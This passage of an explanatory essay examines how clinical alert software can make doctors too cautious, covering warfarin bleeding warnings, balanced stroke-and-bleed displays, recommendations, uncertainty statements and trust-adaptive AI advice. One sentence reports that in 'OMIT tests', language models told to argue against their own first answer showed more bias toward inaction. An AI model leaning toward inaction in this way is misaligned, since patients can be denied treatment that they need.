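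Since nobody can tell which of the untreated patients needed warfarin, auditors have to compare each patient's stroke risk with a threshold, calculated as in the rivaroxaban example. A meta-analysis cited by Amin and colleagues found that drugs of warfarin's type cut strokes by 64%. If warfarin caused one extra serious bleed a year per 100 patients, and a bleed were as bad as a stroke, the drug would be worth giving to patients with a yearly stroke risk above 1.6% (1% divided by 0.64). Suppose doctors who saw a warning left many patients above that threshold untreated, while doctors who didn't see it treated similar patients. The warning would have made the doctors who saw it too cautious, even if few of the untreated patients later had a stroke.

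### Showing both harms

The obvious remedy for a message that mentions only bleeding is to mention strokes as well. In an experiment reported in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (Conlon, 2025), telling participants the value of a desirable feature greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the value. A stroke figure could therefore affect a doctor's decision even if the doctor already knew it.

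The two harms should use the same denominator and the same period. An invented display might look like this:

| Of 1,000 patients like this one, in a year | Without warfarin | With warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Have a stroke | 50 | 18 |
| Have a serious bleed | 10 | 25 |

Software could present the same facts as "warfarin multiplies the risk of serious bleeding by 2.5 and lowers the risk of stroke by 3.2 percentage points". Both statements are true, but the harm sounds large and the benefit small. The evidence for using equal denominators is indirect and comes mainly from experiments on wording, such as the one in which "20 out of every 100" alarmed clinicians more than "20%".

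Trials of alerts about untreated stroke risk test part of the remedy. Amin and colleagues pooled nine such trials, with 25,573 patients, and found no clear increase in anticoagulant prescribing (relative risk 1.06, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.14). Results varied between trials far more than chance would explain. In one American hospital trial, according to The Hospitalist, patients whose doctors got the alert were more than twice as likely as other patients to be on an anticoagulant. That trial enrolled only untreated patients, so it had more room for improvement than trials where most patients were already on the drug.

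The Hospitalist also reports fewer deaths in the alert group, but death rates were similar when that trial and its successor were combined, with 33 deaths among 643 patients in the alert groups and 34 among 613 in the control groups. Amin and colleagues also found a large fall in strokes and other clots, based on 8 events among 16,056 patients. That number of patients is too large to exclude the Swedish trial, in which Karlsson and colleagues recorded nearly 50 such events per 1,000 patients, so the pooled count must omit most of those events.

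A stroke figure also won't change some doctors' reasons for not prescribing. In the trials that recorded reasons, doctors cited bleeding risk for about 21% of untreated patients, the patient's refusal for 13% and the risk of falls for 11%.

### Adding a recommendation to a score

Doctors who see only a risk score must decide for themselves how much risk justifies treatment. Researchers at the University Medical Center Utrecht studied a score that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, which anesthesiologists can prevent with drugs. They tested the same score with and without a recommendation.

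In the first study, Kappen and colleagues randomly assigned 79 anesthesiologists, who treated more than 12,000 patients, to see or not see each patient's predicted risk of feeling sick on screen. Seeing the risk led doctors to give more preventive drugs but did not detectably reduce how many patients felt sick. *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic* reports an odds ratio of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.10).

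The researchers then added a recommendation on how many drugs to give. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) compares 1,483 patients treated before and after the change. Anesthesiologists gave higher-risk patients an average of 0.5 more drugs, and the odds of nausea and vomiting fell by 40% overall and 55% among high-risk patients.

This second study was not randomized, and 34 of its 42 attending anesthesiologists had taken part in the first study and seen the results, which might have changed their habits. But both the extra drugs and the benefit were concentrated among higher-risk patients, as one would expect if the recommendation caused them. Kappen and colleagues suggest that a probability without a recommendation takes effort to use, especially for doctors who decide by intuition or have more pressing worries than nausea.

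A recommendation can also make people less cautious, as Albright found with Kentucky's judges, but it moves the choice of threshold from the doctor to the designer. A designer who fears lawsuits might choose the wrong threshold, and every doctor who followed the advice would make the same mistake.

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes something between a score and a recommendation. The software sorts scores into a few categories, with cut-offs chosen to offset people's known biases. For instance, if doctors overreact to a 4% risk of bleeding, the software could put 4% in the same category as 1%. This doesn't deceive anyone, but it hides detail that a specialist might want.

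### Fewer alerts, sorted by importance

In the earlier example of 10,000 orders, doctors saw 1,080 alerts, of which 90 were correct. Suppose the software could select 200 of those alerts, including 70 of the correct ones. If only those 200 interrupted doctors and the rest appeared quietly in a corner of the screen, 35% of interruptions would be correct instead of 8%. But 20 dangerous orders would get only a quiet notice, and doctors might assume that any order without an interruption was safe.

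There is little direct evidence for this kind of sorting. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* reports that research supports ranking information by clinical importance, including by color, but this is evidence about what clinicians find acceptable rather than what helps patients.

Another approach is to make alerts harder to dismiss, but this is risky if they are often wrong. In a Dutch trial described in *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease*, family doctors got pop-up advice on preventing strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation. Some doctors had to give a reason for declining the advice, and others did not. Overall, 55% of patients whose doctors got advice received treatment that followed the guidelines, compared with 50% of patients whose doctors got none, a difference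 that could be due to chance. The trial included only 39 doctors, too few to settle whether requiring a reason makes a difference.

### Stating uncertainty

An advisor can also tell doctors how likely its advice is to be wrong. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people online to identify plants and animals in photographs, using ranked suggestions from an AI system. The roughly half who also saw the probability of each suggestion were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, and the two groups were about equally confident. But both groups would have done better by always picking the AI's first suggestion, which was right 59% of the time.

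Mistaking one animal for another does no harm, so the experiment can't show whether stating uncertainty makes people more or less cautious. Stating uncertainty could make them more cautious, as it did when students saw how much reviewers disagreed about a project. A message such as "this bleeding warning is wrong nine times in ten" might avoid this problem, because the uncertainty is about the warning, not the drug.

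### "Look here" or "play this move"

An advisor can tell people that a decision deserves care without describing a harm. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with chess, where a computer can judge every move, and reported the results in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* (INSEAD Knowledge). About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games. In some games, the software showed them the best move at critical moments. In others, it marked those moments as important without suggesting a move, and in the rest it gave no help.

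When the software named the best move, players improved most on that move, but they then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. One said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Another possible reason is that the best move led to positions the players would not have chosen and did not understand. When the software only marked the moment, players improved less at that point but also played better afterwards. Players did better with either kind of help than with none.

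Skill made a large difference. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a named move from the "look here" signal alone, while weaker players gained less. So a consultant might need only "check this order", while a community health worker might need to be told what to do. Skill could also help explain why the Utrecht anesthesiologists did better with a recommendation, since nausea was not their main concern and they may have given it little thought.

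Chess players have to move, so the experiment can't measure a preference for inaction. The advice was also almost always right. But a "look here" signal has an advantage for reducing excessive caution because it prompts people to think without favoring either choice.

### Adapting advice to trust

Doctors follow an advisor's false alarms when they trust it too much and ignore its good advice when they trust it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested advice that changes with the user's trust. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 synthetic patients. For every problem, they answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

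The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The software added reasons for its answer when trust was low (below 5) and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was high (above 8). Across the tasks, the supporting reasons reduced wrongful rejections at low trust by 13 to 31%, and the opposing reasons reduced wrongful acceptances at high trust by 10 to 23%. People's final answers improved in both cases. A forced ten-second pause also helped laypeople who trusted the AI too much. Giving supporting reasons every time, whatever the level of trust, made the doctors less accurate.

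A hospital would find this hard to copy, because doctors rarely learn the right answer right away and wouldn't rate their trust after every order. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behavior, their best method's estimates correlated only about 0.5 with the trust people reported. Each version of the test also had only 20 doctors. The study counted wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection as equally bad, the same flaw that makes accuracy a poor test of caution.

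The most useful information an advisor can add to a warning is probably the reasons against following it. A bleeding alert could include, "This may not apply if the patient has taken both drugs for months without trouble." Those reasons would have to be correct, and in the OMIT tests, telling models to argue against their own first answer increased their bias toward inaction.

### When a one-sided warning is right

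One objection to balanced warnings is that a prompt to act may lead to needless treatment. *Outcomes of clinical decision support systems in real-world perioperative care* describes a Dutch study of 2,662 patients in which software reminded doctors to prevent nausea after surgery. The share of high-risk patients who got the drug dexamethasone rose from 82% to 91%, as intended, but the share among low-risk patients also rose, from 14% to 21%. Showing a stroke figure next to every warfarin order could similarly encourage doctors to prescribe the drug to patients whose stroke risk is too low to justify it.

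Balancing a warning with the risks of inaction can also hide a serious danger. Suppose a patient has recently bled into the brain, so that warfarin's harm is 200 units and its benefit is 10. The action threshold is then 200/210, or about 95%. No realistic risk of stroke would reach that threshold, so a stroke figure beside the warning could only make the danger look like one consideration among several. Similarly, a warning about isotretinoin in pregnancy doesn't need to mention that untreated acne can scar.

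A one-sided warning is right when information about the other side could not reasonably change the decision. This includes cases of extreme danger and cases where an equally good alternative is available. A one-sided warning can also be right when there is no time to weigh both sides. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot who has to change course at once to avoid a collision.

For most patients with atrial fibrillation, a warning about bleeding should also include the risk of stroke, because that risk could change the decision. If a one-sided warning is justified for most patients but not all, it should name the exceptions. The Pennsylvania alert did this for only one of its two drugs.
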